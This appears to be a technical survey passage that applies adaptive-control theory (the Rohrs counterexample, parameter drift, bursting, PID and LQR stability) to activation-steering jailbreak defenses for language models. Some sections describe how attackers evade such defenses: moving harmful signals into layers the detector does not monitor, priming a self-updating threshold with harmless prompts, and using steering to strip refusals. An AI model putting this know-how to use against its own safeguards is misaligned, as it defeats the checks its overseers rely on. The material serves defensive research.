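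### Where fixed steering rules belong

A steering defense can be classified by what its correction depends on. If it depends only on current readings and constants set before deployment, the defense has no memory from one prompt to the next. This is true of AdaSteer, CAST and *AlphaSteer*, whose learned map is a fixed matrix, as *PatchBench* explains. InferAligner, a baseline in *TERM* (2026), takes its vectors from a separate aligned model and applies them through a gate. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that steering defenses in general derive their directions from a fixed calibration set, and these directions then have to work on new prompts.

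*CounterSteer* (2026), a defense against prompt injection, is simpler still. Whether it steers depends only on where the text came from. While the model reads text returned by a tool, the defense subtracts a fixed direction with a fixed strength, then restores the activation's original magnitude.

Strictly, a gain scheduler adjusts the gain of a feedback loop, so AdaSteer and CAST don't quite qualify because they are feedforward within an answer. Their settings also stay fixed until the next prompt. ASTRA is closer to a scheduler whose variable changes during an answer, since it takes a new reading at every token.

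Feedback alone doesn't make a defense adaptive either. In PID steering, Nguyen and colleagues feed errors forward from layer to layer with fixed gains. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) introduces A-LQR, which approximates the model's layers as linear and computes a gain for each one. At every layer, it multiplies the difference between the reading and a target by that layer's gain, which doesn't change in response to the error.

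### When an attacker sets the scheduling variable

Airspeed changes gradually because an aircraft has mass, but the defense's reading can jump across its whole range in one turn if a user follows a recipe question with a jailbreak. If the defense reads every token, the reading can also jump within an answer. Nothing in the model limits how fast the reading changes, so the slow-variation theorems don't guarantee stability. The defended model may still be stable, because those theorems give only sufficient conditions.

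For defenses that read the prompt once, the bigger problem is that an attacker can break the link between the reading and the correction needed. That link is only a pattern found in the calibration prompts. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) found that detectors are brittle when they read a single layer or compare activations with a fixed refusal vector. An attacker who knows the detector can shift the harmful signal into parts of the network that it doesn't monitor. A steering defense that relies on a similar reading would then choose the wrong strength. The link can also weaken without such an attacker. *Steering Beyond the Support* attributes existing steering methods' failures on new jailbreaks to their small, static training sets.

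### Defenses that update themselves in deployment

A defense can respond to changing attacks by continuing to learn, which makes it adaptive control in the strict sense. *Test-Time Immunization* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak defense of this kind. It changes the model's weights instead of adding a steering vector, but it uses the model's activations to decide when to change them. After the model answers, a small classifier uses activations from an intermediate layer to detect whether a jailbreak succeeded. If so, the system stores the prompt with a refusal as the correct answer, then trains a small set of added weights in the later layers on the stored examples. It also retrains the classifier. This fits the definition of adaptive control from Landau and colleagues because the system has a performance measurement, a target (no successful jailbreaks) and parameters that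 change in response.

The defense learned quickly. Figstep benchmark attacks, which hide instructions in pictures of text, always succeeded against the image-reading model LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-7B when it had no defense. With the defense, 1.4% succeeded over the whole test and none in the second half. On LLaMA3-8B, the success rate of an attack that fills the prompt with examples of harmful answers fell from 94.3% to 1.0%, even though the classifier caught only 40% of the attempts. The first few attacks get through because the defense has to learn from them, a period control engineers call the adaptation transient.

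Yu and colleagues also found a harmful feedback loop. In one variant, the classifier read the last layer, which was being changed by training. False alarms increased, so harmless prompts entered the training data as jailbreaks, and the model learned to refuse more of them. On LLaMA3-8B, it refused 19.7% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.2% for the full method. The variant also lacked a token that the full method adds to improve detection, so reading a layer that was being trained may not explain the whole difference. A fixed rule can't produce this feedback loop, because the loop needs errors that carry over from one prompt to the next.

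*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) applies continual learning to a text classifier that screens prompts. The classifier flags prompts that differ from its training data as possible new jailbreaks and learns from them, reaching a 100% defense success rate after a median of two updates. It kept an F1 score of 85% on the original kinds of prompt.

Other systems update only a threshold. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) compares several rules for doing so, including one taken from the proportional term of a PID controller. Applied to a steering gate that opens above a threshold τ, a rule of this type could be

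new τ = τ + η·(α − miss)

where miss is 1 if a harmful prompt got through and 0 otherwise, α is the acceptable miss rate, and η is the step size. With α at 2%, one miss lowers the threshold by 0.98η, and 49 prompts without a miss raise it by the same amount. The threshold is a running total of past errors, so an attacker could raise it by sending harmless prompts before the real attack. *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (2026) studies a related risk in models that keep training on users' queries, where updates from an attacker's early messages persist into later turns.

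A good fixed design may reduce the need for updating. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested thresholds for approving a model's tool calls, with a 2% limit on violations, while the detector's readings grew noisier. With a single fixed threshold, violations rose from 1.7% to 5.7%. Recalibrating online kept the rate stable, but so did fixed thresholds set separately for different roles within a tool call, which gave violation rates of 0.5% to 1.0%. Online recalibration roughly halved that rate when the noise was high. Landau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from simulations of a plant whose resonance changes partway through. A robust fixed controller handled the change immediately, while an adaptive one needed time to recover, and they advise engineers to start with the robust design.

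The clearest case of activation steering with memory comes from coding agents. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, choose among K steering policies at each turn of a task. Before each turn the algorithm receives a hint, a predicted reward for every policy, which can come from the activations. It sees the actual reward only as a total at the end of the task. It then updates its running scores:

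G_b = G_(b−1) + M_b + D_b

Here M_b is the sum of the hints during task b, and D_b is an estimate of their error. The estimate is nonzero only for tasks in which a single policy ran from start to finish, because otherwise the total can't be credited to one policy. The method beat both fixed steering and a simpler online learner on two coding benchmarks.

Luan and colleagues prove a bound on regret, which is how much more reward the best single policy would have earned than the algorithm did. The bound's leading term grows as √(K·V), where V is the sum of the hints' squared errors, with more weight on longer tasks. The proof assumes that rewards don't depend on the algorithm's random choices. That is reasonable for a list of software bugs, but not for an attacker who revises each prompt after seeing the last response. Low regret also doesn't provide much protection if every candidate policy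 fails against a new jailbreak. However far the scores drift, though, the steering can't become stronger than the strongest candidate policy, which would help a safety defense.

The table compares the main theoretical results with three types of defense. "Updated in deployment" covers Test-Time Immunization, moving thresholds and Luan and colleagues' method.

| Result | Main assumptions | One reading per prompt (CAST, AdaSteer) | Repeated readings, fixed constants (ASTRA, PID steering, A-LQR) | Updated in deployment |
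|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-reference stability proof | Parameters update from measured error; plant has the assumed form; no disturbances | Doesn't apply, no updates | Doesn't apply, no updates | Updates from error, but the other assumptions fail |
| No parameter drift | Constants never change after deployment | Met | Met | Not met |
| Slow-variation theorems | Feedback loop is stable at every frozen setting; setting changes slowly | No loop within an answer; attacker can change the setting abruptly between turns | Frozen stability needs checking; ASTRA's readings can jump between tokens | Small update steps help, but frozen stability still needs checking |
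| Correctness of the schedule | Reading determines the correction needed | Plausible for prompts like the calibration set; attacker can break it | Same | Updates can restore the link after some attacks succeed |
| Input-to-state stability | Errors shrink at each step apart from bounded disturbances | No loop within an answer | Possible from layer to layer; needs checking for each model | Needs limits on the parameters too |
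| Regret bound | Rewards don't depend on the algorithm's random choices | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Proved only for Luan and colleagues' method; fails if the attacker reacts to its choices |

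## How adaptive controllers become unstable

The stability proof for the adaptive thermostat assumes a first-order plant and no disturbances after the start, and real plants meet neither condition. In *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (1982), Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded that engineers could not confidently use any of the adaptive algorithms they examined, because instability was highly probable. They developed the argument in a 1983 report and a 1985 journal paper, and its central example became known as the Rohrs counterexample. The argument is relevant to defenses that keep learning in deployment, not to those with fixed rules.

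### Why the update law has unbounded gain

An adaptive controller of this kind processes the error in three steps. It multiplies the error e by a signal w, such as the measured output or the dial setting. It integrates the product to get a parameter, then multiplies the parameter by w again to get its contribution to the control input. Leaving out the minus sign and the adaptation speed, the result is

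correction(t) = w(t) · ∫ w(τ)·e(τ) dτ

Suppose that both signals contain a sine wave of the same frequency:

w = b + c·sin(ωt)

e = a·sin(ωt + φ)

The product of two sine waves with the same frequency doesn't average to zero. It contains the constant (ac/2)·cos φ, which integration turns into a steadily growing parameter. After the second multiplication, the correction contains the term

(ac²/2)·cos φ · t · sin(ωt)

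An error of constant size therefore produces a correction that grows in proportion to time. With a = 0.1, c = 1 and φ = 0, the correction's amplitude is 0.5 after 10 seconds and 5 after 100 seconds. Rohrs and colleagues define the gain as the largest possible ratio of output size to input size, where a signal's size is the square root of its square integrated over time. Over a run of length T, this ratio grows roughly in proportion to T, so the gain is infinite. A fixed proportional controller has the same finite gain K however long it runs.

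Rohrs and colleagues found the same multiply-integrate-multiply structure in all the algorithms they studied, four classes in continuous time and three in discrete time. The stability proofs for these algorithms assume that the plant never delays a sine wave by more than a quarter of a cycle. Under that assumption, the structure is safe because the correction keeps acting in the intended direction as it grows. Unmodeled dynamics can add enough delay to break the assumption.

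### The plant in the counterexample

The designer believes that the plant is 2/(s+1). In this notation s stands for differentiation, so the expression means dy/dt = −y + 2u, where u is the control input and y the output. The real plant is

2/(s+1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

The second factor is the unmodeled dynamics. It has almost no effect on slow signals, and its transients die away about 15 times as fast as those of the first factor. The reference model is 3/(s+3). With r again standing for the dial setting, the controller is

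u = k_y·y + k_r·r

The controller updates both parameters by the rule from the previous section, with an adaptation speed of 1. If the designer's model were right, the ideal values would be k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5. The simulations start near these values, at k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14.

Freezing the parameters shows which values are safe. The loop's behavior then depends on the roots of

s³ + 31s² + 259s + (229 − 458k_y)

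At k_y = −0.65 the last term is about 527. By Routh's stability test, a cubic s³ + As² + Bs + C with positive coefficients describes a stable system exactly when A·B is greater than C. Here A·B is 31 × 259 = 8,029, so the frozen loop becomes unstable once k_y falls below −17.03. The designer's model has no such limit, because it predicts that errors shrink as e^(−(1 − 2k_y)t), which is always faster for a more negative k_y.

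### A sine wave at the wrong frequency

A linear plant turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and a delay. Engineers express the delay as a phase lag, where 360 degrees is a full cycle. At a lag of 180 degrees, the output is upside down relative to the input.

To find the response at frequency ω, replace s with iω. For the starting parameters the cubic becomes

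(527 − 31ω²) + i·(259ω − ω³)

The imaginary part is zero at ω = √259, or about 16.1 radians per second. The real part there is −7,502, so the response from dial to output is 527/(−7,502), or about −0.07, where the minus sign represents the 180-degree lag.

The update law's corrections are meant to oppose the error, but at 16.1 rad/s they arrive half a cycle late and reinforce it. At first the loop passes on so little of a signal at this frequency that the reinforcement dies out. But the correction keeps growing, and eventually the signal gets larger with each trip around the loop.

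Rohrs and colleagues tested this with r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, choosing a large sine wave so that the failure would come quickly. The output's oscillation and the parameters grew at a steady rate, and then all the signals rose sharply, within the 20 seconds plotted. The parameters were then still well inside the range that a linear analysis had found stable, so checking every setting with the parameters held fixed would have missed this failure.

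A slightly larger sine wave at 8 rad/s caused no instability. The phase lag at that frequency is 133 degrees, so the plant doesn't fully reverse the correction. Rohrs and colleagues call their explanation heuristic and rely on simulations to support it. The table lists their main runs with this plant.

| Dial setting r | Disturbance added to the output | Time plotted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | 20 s | Unstable |
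| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | 20 s | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | About 70 s | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | About 560 s | Unstable after slow drift |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | About 1,100 s | Unstable after slow drift |

### Parameter drift

The fourth run used the same frequency that was harmless in the second, this time as a disturbance. The output appeared to settle into a small, steady oscillation while k_y kept falling until the loop failed. The disturbance enters both the measured output and the error, so their product contains the square of a sine wave, which is never negative. The update law integrates this squared term, so k_y moves in one direction.

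The fifth run is simple enough to work out by hand. With the dial at zero, the update rule again reduces to

dk_y/dt = −m²

where m is the measured output. Like k₁ under the ten pushes, k_y can only fall. If k_y changes slowly, the measurement stays close to its steady value for the current setting, which is m = d/(1 − 2k_y) for a constant disturbance d. A more negative k_y makes the error smaller but never zero. Substituting this into the update rule and integrating from k_y = −0.65 gives

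(1 − 2k_y)³ = 2.3³ + 6d²·t

For d = 3, k_y passes −17.03 after about 800 seconds. This fits the published run, where the output stayed constant with a nonzero error for a long time before the instability appeared.

In the formula, the time to failure is also proportional to 1/d². Rohrs and colleagues report the same inverse-square relation, where d is the part of the disturbance that the loop leaves in the output. With a disturbance of 0.3, failure would take about 22 hours, 100 times as long as with a disturbance of 3.

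They stress that drift ends in instability however small the disturbance, provided that it lasts, but this can take so long that it doesn't matter. *Adaptive Control in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs's 1982 doctoral thesis, included a simulation that became unstable under a constant disturbance of three millionths. Bernie Cyr and Peter Kokotovic then pointed out errors in the early simulations, and the corrected report used disturbances of 0.1 to 3. With that report's settings, the formula above gives about 25 million years for a disturbance of three millionths to cause instability.

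The loop can fail sooner when the unmodeled dynamics oscillate more readily. In another run, Rohrs and colleagues replaced the second factor with 100/(s² + 8s + 100), for which Routh's test puts the limit on k_y at about −4.4 instead of −17. A disturbance of only 0.1 sin 8t made the parameter drift more slowly, but it had less distance to cover before reaching the limit, so the loop failed in about the same time as with 0.5 sin 8t. Filtering the error didn't solve the problem either, and it lowered the frequency at which an input could destabilize the loop.

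*Physical AI*, a 2026 survey, adds sensor bias to the causes of drift, and a safety defense could easily have the same problem. The moving threshold from the previous section changes by η·(α − miss) after each prompt. Suppose the acceptable miss rate α is 2%, but the classifier that counts misses wrongly reports one on 3% of prompts, regardless of the threshold. The threshold then falls by an average of 0.01η per prompt until the gate opens on every prompt. This rule has no second multiplication, so it can't reproduce the 16.1 rad/s failure, but integrating a persistent error is enough to cause drift.

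### Persistent excitation

In the run with the dial at 2, both parameters drifted together. For the output to settle at the right value, they only have to satisfy

k_r = 0.5 − k_y

The ideal pair (−1, 1.5) is on this line, and so is the pair (−17, 17.5), which is at the edge of instability. A constant dial setting gives the controller no information about which pair is right, so nothing stops a disturbance from pushing the parameters along the line.

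Persistent excitation is the condition that rules this out. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, states it with a vector w(t) that lists the signals multiplying each parameter. There must be a window length T and a number μ > 0 such that, for all t beyond some starting time,

∫ from t to t+T of w(τ)·w(τ)ᵀ dτ ≥ μ·I

where I is the identity matrix. In other words, take any fixed direction v of length 1. In every window of length T, the integral of (v·w)² must be at least μ. With the dial at 2 and the output settled at 2, w is (2, 2). In the direction (1, −1)/√2, which is the direction of the line above, v·w is zero and the condition fails. A sine wave on the dial can satisfy it, because the plant changes the wave's size and timing, so the output is no longer a copy of the input.

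If the plant has the assumed form, persistent excitation makes the parameters converge exponentially to their ideal values. The loop then tolerates some disturbance and modeling error, though Rohrs and colleagues warn that the tolerable amount may be extremely small. They also point out that the inputs that destabilized their simulations count as persistently exciting by the usual measure. The excitation has to be at low frequencies, where the designer's model is accurate, and strong enough to outweigh the disturbances.

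*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that excitation, or perturbing a system to learn about it, conflicts with holding the system steady, and that many adaptive controllers have strong tracking guarantees without any excitation. In a deployed language model, the designer can't choose the excitation anyway, since users, including attackers, write the prompts.

### Bursting

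Some adaptive systems run quietly for a long time, oscillate violently for a short while, then go quiet again. Control engineers call this bursting. B. D. O. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) showed it in several widely used algorithms. Espana and Praly (1993) summarize Anderson's explanation as a lack of persistent excitation in the presence of random disturbances. During the quiet phase, the parameters drift with little visible effect until the loop becomes unstable. The resulting oscillation excites the system and, if it carries enough information, drives the parameters back to good values. Then the drift starts again.

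Tsakalis proves that a burst doesn't require a large disturbance. Consider a system that estimates a single number θ from measurements

y = w·θ + d

where the true θ is 1 and the disturbance d never exceeds 0.01. Let the signal w be 0.001 for a long time, and let d be 0.01. The measurement is then 0.011, exactly what an undisturbed system with θ = 11 would produce. An algorithm that learns correctly from clean data must therefore converge to 11. Its prediction error during this phase shrinks to zero, so everything appears to be in order. Now let w jump to 1. The algorithm predicts 11, the true value is about 1, and the error is about 10.

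Making the disturbance smaller doesn't help in the worst case, because w can be smaller too. Tsakalis shows that the largest error depends on the size of the signal and on how wrong the estimate is allowed to be. Even the tiny signal meets the formal definition of persistent excitation, with a very small μ, but the strength of the excitation relative to the disturbance is what matters.

The plant can also change during a quiet spell, which can cause a burst even without a disturbance. If the true θ changes while w is zero, the measurements don't show the change, and the error appears only when w becomes nonzero again.

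An adaptive controller contributed to the fatal crash of an X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft in 1967. The aircraft was the third X-15 built and the only one with an adaptive flight control system. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, it entered uncontrolled flight at 230,000 feet and nearly Mach 5 on November 15, killing its pilot, Michael J. Adams. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reproduces the aircraft's behavior in a simulation that includes a detailed model of the controller. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, so the crash isn't a clean case of drift or bursting. The same article describes an adaptive system planned for NASA's Space Launch System rocket that borrows ideas from the X-15, so the agency still considered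 adaptive control usable.

### The dispute over the counterexample

The journal printed the 1985 paper with a commentary by Karl Johan Åström, whose self-tuning regulator was among the algorithms the paper criticized. Åström accepted the simulations but argued that unbounded gain was only part of the problem. A constant dial setting supplies enough information to determine only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so the parameters could end up anywhere on a curve and drift along it. A sine wave supplies enough information for two parameters, and Åström argued that the unmodeled dynamics would then do no harm if the wave was slow and large enough. For other inputs, he summarized his advice as "don't fit a model to bad data", meaning that the controller could monitor the excitation and add a test signal or stop adapting when the excitation was too weak.

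The two explanations are compatible. The update law's gain can let a small error build up without limit, and Åström's account explains why nothing corrects the parameters. They suggest different remedies, and Åström's requires either some control over the input or a willingness to stop learning.

In 1983, Rohrs and colleagues reported that the existing algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. By 1985 they had softened this conclusion, accepting the algorithms where a known stable backup controller or another safety net was available. *Robust Redesign of Adaptive Control*, published in 1984, had reached a less drastic result for controllers that hold a plant at a fixed value. With unmodeled dynamics, these controllers were no longer guaranteed to be stable from every starting point, but they still worked from a region of starting points.

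Critics and defenders of adaptive control then worked together on *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (Rohrs, Stein and Åström, 1985), which explains why many adaptive controllers were running in industry without trouble. Most of them sampled the plant slowly. An adaptive controller can be robust if it samples at a frequency below the range where the designer's model becomes unreliable. In the counterexample, the transients of the unmodeled dynamics shrink by a factor of more than 1,000 in half a second, so a controller that acted twice a second would act after they had died away. However, sampling this slowly makes control too slow for some applications.

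Later proofs limit the parameters' range. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) analyzes a first-order plant with one adaptive feedback parameter and uses projection, which stops the parameter at a preset bound. It proves that the error stays bounded for every bounded dial setting if two main conditions hold. First, the allowed range must contain the ideal parameter for every plant the designer considers possible. Second, the loop must be stable for all those plants, including their unmodeled dynamics, when the parameter is fixed at its most negative value.

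A large error quickly drives the parameter to its negative limit, where the loop is stable, so the error shrinks. The parameter may later move away from that limit and the error may grow again, but each time the large error drives the parameter back to the limit and then shrinks.

The Rohrs plant meets these conditions if the limit is suitable. Suppose the designer knows that the input gain is 2 and that the plant's own rate is between −1 and 1 (it is actually −1). Then any limit on the size of k_y between 2 and about 13 works. Without a limit, k_y eventually drifts past −17.

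In *Robust Adaptive Control w/ applications in flight control*, Hussain (2019) extended the method to higher-order plants and showed that its stability guarantees can come close to the actual limits. For one plant with a delayed control input, the proof guaranteed stability for delays of up to 230 milliseconds, and the system became unstable at 245. An earlier analysis had guaranteed stability only up to 4 milliseconds. Hussain also simulated a plant with the unmodeled dynamics from the Rohrs example. With sine-wave inputs between about 0.8 and 4.7 rad/s, far below the critical frequency of 16.1 rad/s, the parameters settled and the tracking error died away.

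A wider parameter range lets the controller handle more plants but makes it tolerate fewer kinds of unmodeled dynamics. Bounded errors can also be large. Tsakalis notes that modified algorithms of this kind keep every signal finite but can still burst.

Some newer designs avoid parameter drift. *Partial-State DADS Control for Matched Unmodeled Dynamics* (2025) describes a controller with a single adaptive gain that stops changing when the error is small enough. Its proof rules out drift for disturbances of any size, and the designer doesn't need to know a bound on them.

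Hussain's guarantees apply to linear, time-invariant plants whose full state the controller can measure. The measurement requirement is the easier one to meet, because a defense that runs inside a language model can read every activation. But the model isn't linear, and a designer would first have to find a parameter limit at which the loop is stable on every kind of prompt the model might receive.

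## Stability from layer to layer

A steering rule with fixed gains has no parameters that can drift, but it can still overcorrect. When it acts at every layer, each layer is one time step of a feedback loop, so a 32-layer model runs 32 steps per token.

### The error equation

Nguyen and colleagues take this view of depth in PID Steering, which computes steering vectors with a PID controller. They start from pairs of prompts, one showing the wanted behavior and one the unwanted. For a refusal defense, a pair could be a harmful prompt that the model refuses and a jailbreak that it answers. Let x⁺(k) and x⁻(k) be their activations at layer k, and let f be the layer's computation. The correction u(k) goes only to the unwanted one:

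x⁺(k+1) = f(x⁺(k))

x⁻(k+1) = f(x⁻(k) + u(k))

The error is the gap between them, e = x⁺ − x⁻, and after the correction a gap of e − u remains. If this gap is small, the layer acts on it like multiplication by a matrix A. This matrix, the layer's Jacobian, records how much each entry of the output changes when an entry of the input changes slightly. Each pair therefore follows

e(k+1) ≈ A(k)·(e(k) − u(k))

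PID Steering works with averages over all the pairs, and averaging adds one more term:

e(k+1) = A(k)e(k) − A(k)u(k) + w(k)

Here e and A are averages. The disturbance w appears because both quantities vary between pairs, and the average of a product differs from the product of the averages. If one pair has A = 0.8 and e = 1, and another has A = 1 and e = 2, the products average 1.4, while the product of the averages is 1.35. The difference, 0.05, is w. The disturbance also includes the effect of the layer's curvature, which the matrix A leaves out and which matters most under strong steering. It does not represent an attacker's wording, because the whole equation describes the calibration prompts.

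### Why proportional steering leaves an error

With proportional steering, u = Kp·e, and the equation becomes

e(k+1) = A(1 − Kp)·e(k) + w

Suppose e is a single number, A is always 0.9, Kp is 0.5 and w is 0.2. Each layer then multiplies the error by 0.45 and adds 0.2. Starting from 1, the error falls to 0.65, 0.49, 0.42 and 0.39 over the first four layers, and eventually settles at 0.2/(1 − 0.45), or about 0.36. This is the same kind of steady-state error as the thermostat's.

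A higher gain reduces the remaining error. At Kp = 1, the correction removes the whole error before each layer, leaving only the 0.2 that the layer adds. Between 1 and about 2.11, the final error is smaller still, but the error swings above and below its final value before settling. Above about 2.11, the swings grow from layer to layer.

For real layers, let M be the largest factor by which any layer can enlarge an error in any direction. Nguyen and colleagues prove that proportional steering is input-to-state stable when the gain Kp is between 1 − 1/M and 1 + 1/M.

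### Adding an integral term

The integral term adds up the errors from earlier layers:

u(k) = Kp·e(k) + Ki·s(k), where s(k+1) = s(k) + e(k)

If A and w are the same at every layer and the loop settles, the sum s must stop changing, which requires e to be zero. The correction continues after the error reaches zero because s keeps its accumulated value, which is exactly enough to cancel w at each layer. In the one-number example, this value is w/(A·Ki).

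The correction enters before the layer, so it can cancel w only in directions in which the layer's output responds to its input. If one entry of the output never responded, the error there would persist, and s would grow by that error at every layer. Residual connections make this less of a problem because they add each layer's input to its output. A more practical limit is that layers have different weights, so the value of s that cancels w changes from layer to layer, and some error remains while s adjusts.

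The integral term can also make the loop unstable. In the example, the error's growth factor per layer, λ, satisfies

λ² − 1.45λ + (0.45 + 0.9·Ki) = 0

When the loop oscillates, the two solutions are a complex pair, and the last term is the square of their size. The oscillation shrinks if that term is below 1, so Ki must be less than 0.61. Nguyen and colleagues state the general condition as

q + Mh < 1

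where q is an upper limit on the size of A(1 − Kp) and h is the size of Ki. The example has q = 0.45 and M = 0.9, which gives the same limit of 0.61.

### A gap in the stability proof

The condition is correct for this example, but the published proof doesn't establish it in general. Nguyen and colleagues bound the sizes of e and s with a simpler system whose growth factors satisfy (λ − q)(λ − 1) − Mh = 0. The constant term of the expanded equation is q − Mh, but they write q + Mh. With the correct sign, one growth factor is above 1 for every positive integral gain, so the bound grows without limit and can't establish stability.

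The condition can also hold while the error grows, because it ignores the signs of A and Ki. If A is −0.9 instead of 0.9, each layer reverses the error. With Kp = 0.5 and Ki = 0.5, q + Mh is then 0.9, so the condition holds, but the error grows by about 26% per layer. A negative Ki causes the same problem when A is positive. Nevertheless, the stability interval that Nguyen and colleagues report for Gemma-2-9B runs from −0.23 to 0.23.

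They do report that, in practice, layers don't reverse the error along its initial direction. The one-number example with positive A is therefore a reasonable guide for that direction if Ki is also positive. For a proportional-integral gate that runs from token to token, Eshraghi and colleagues calculate the loop's largest growth factor directly, which accounts for the signs.

The reported intervals also indicate how conservative the condition is. They apply at Kp = 1, where q is zero and the limit on Ki is 1/M. The limits of 0.23 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.1355 for Gemma-2-2B therefore imply that M is about 4.3 and 7.4, respectively. Under the theorem for proportional steering, Kp would have to be within 0.23 of 1 on the larger model and within 0.14 on the smaller. An unsteered model has Kp = 0, far outside both ranges, yet it works normally. M describes error growth in the worst direction at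 the worst layer, and typical errors grow much less.

### What instability means in 32 layers

The table continues the example over 32 layers, with Kp = 0.5, w = 0.2 and a starting error of 1. The overshoot is how far the error first swings past zero. The last column compares the size of the oscillation after 32 layers with its size at the start.

| Integral gain Ki | Stable? | First overshoot | Oscillation after 32 layers |
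|---|---|---|---|
| 0.084 | Yes | 0.01 | None visible |
| 0.5 | Yes | 0.80 | 0.19 times |
| 0.6 | Yes | 0.99 | 0.85 times |
| 0.7 | No | 1.16 | 3.4 times |
| 1.0 | No | 1.58 | 122 times |

The loop's behavior changes gradually around the stability limit, a gain of 0.61. At 0.6 the loop is stable, but most of the oscillation remains after the last layer, while at 0.7 it is unstable but the oscillation grows only 3.4-fold. Even at a gain of 0.5, the stable loop overshoots by 0.80, which might be enough to spoil the text.

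The bound on a lasting disturbance also changes gradually as q passes 1. After n layers, a disturbance of size w can contribute at most w·(1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q) to the error under proportional steering. With q = 0.98 the loop is stable, and the bound over 32 layers is 24 times w. With q = 1.02 stability is no longer guaranteed, but the bound over 32 layers is only 44 times w. A designer therefore needs to know how much the layers amplify an error and how much error the model can tolerate, more than whether the loop would be stable in an infinitely deep network.

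A derivative term reduces the overshoot by adding Kd·(e(k) − e(k−1)) to the correction. While the error is falling quickly, this term is negative, which reduces the correction before the error reaches zero. In the example, Kd = 0.2 cuts the overshoot at Ki = 0.5 from 0.80 to 0.68. It also stabilizes the loop at Ki = 0.7, where the oscillation shrinks to 0.79 times its starting size over 32 layers. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a small enough derivative gain reduces the first overshoot, assuming, among other things, that the error falls steadily beforehand.

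### What the PID Steering tests found

Nguyen and colleagues first measured the average error directly in Qwen2.5-3B and in a 150-layer model with random weights, projecting the error onto its direction at the first layer. The results matched the theory. Proportional steering left a lasting error, the integral term removed it but overshot, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

They then tested whether this made models less toxic, using 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out offensive text. On Gemma2-2B, PID Steering lowered the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51%. The best alternative, a version of the proportional method Mean-AcT that computes its vectors in sequence through the layers, reached 0.68%. Each result varied by about 0.2 points between runs, so the difference is small. On Llama3-8B, PID Steering lowered toxicity from 5.80% to 0.72%, compared with 1.21% for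 the same version of Mean-AcT. PID Steering also modestly reduced accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test, from 53.1% to 51.3% on Gemma2-2B and from 65.3% to 64.5% on Llama3-8B.

The researchers also varied the three gains. On Gemma-2-2B, toxicity fell sharply as Ki rose from 0 to 0.05 and then leveled off. On Gemma-2-9B, they used steering to remove the model's refusals, so this experiment tests a jailbreak rather than a defense. Large values of Ki made steering less effective when Kp was small, and a derivative gain of 0.01 to 0.05 restored its effectiveness. This is what the theory predicts for an oscillating loop. But the researchers measured only the model's output in this sweep, and too much steering could also lower the scores without any oscillation.

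### Why PID Steering has no feedback at run time

PID Steering uses feedback only during calibration, and only in its sequential version. In that version, Nguyen and colleagues run the unwanted prompts through a layer with the earlier corrections in place, measure the new average gap, and compute the next vector from it. The vectors do not change after calibration.

The stability result therefore covers the calibration average and not an individual prompt. Suppose two prompts have activations x₁ and x₂ at some layer, and both receive the correction u. When we subtract one from the other, u cancels:

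x₁(k+1) − x₂(k+1) ≈ A·(x₁(k) − x₂(k))

If a jailbreak starts out further from refusal than the average calibration prompt, only the model's own layers can shrink the difference, because the gains Kp and Ki have no effect on it. Over 32 layers, the difference would shrink to 3% of its original size if A = 0.9 and grow almost fivefold if A = 1.05.

### Activation-LQR

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* criticizes PID Steering on the same grounds, calling it effectively open-loop. In its own method, Activation-LQR (A-LQR), the correction at each layer depends on the current prompt's activation z:

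u = (β* − v·z)·K·v

The unit vector v is the direction of the wanted behavior, found by difference-in-means, and v·z is the reading. The target β* is the average gap at that layer multiplied by a chosen factor λ. Here λ sets the target, not the strength of the correction. The matrix K is the layer's gain.

The gains come from the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method from the 1960s. It minimizes a total cost that charges Q for each unit of squared error and R for each unit of squared correction. The calculation starts at the last layer and works backward, so the gain at each layer takes into account what later layers will do to the correction. For a single number it runs

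K = A·S/(S + R)

new S = A²·S·R/(S + R) + Q

where S is the cost of passing one unit of squared error to the next layer. With A = 0.9 and Q, R and the final S all equal to 1, the last gain is 0.45, and earlier ones quickly approach 0.54. A-LQR adds its correction after the layer, so the error shrinks by a factor of A − K, or about 0.36. This factor equals A·R/(S + R), which always has the same sign as A and is never larger. In one dimension, then, LQR can't overshoot if its model of the layer is right.

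The researchers also derive a bound for real, nonlinear layers. If δ(k) is the distance from a reference path through the layers, then

‖δ(k)‖ ≤ ‖Φ(k,1)‖·‖δ(1)‖ + Σ ‖Φ(k,i+1)‖·(‖ε(i)‖ + L(i)·‖δ(i)‖²/2)

The sum runs over the layers before k. Φ(k,i) is the combined effect of layers i to k − 1 with feedback switched on, ε is the error in the reference path, and L measures each layer's curvature. The bound suits a language model better than a condition such as q < 1 because it adds up the amplification over the actual number of layers. But the right-hand side also contains δ squared, so the bound is of little use once the activation has moved far from the reference path.

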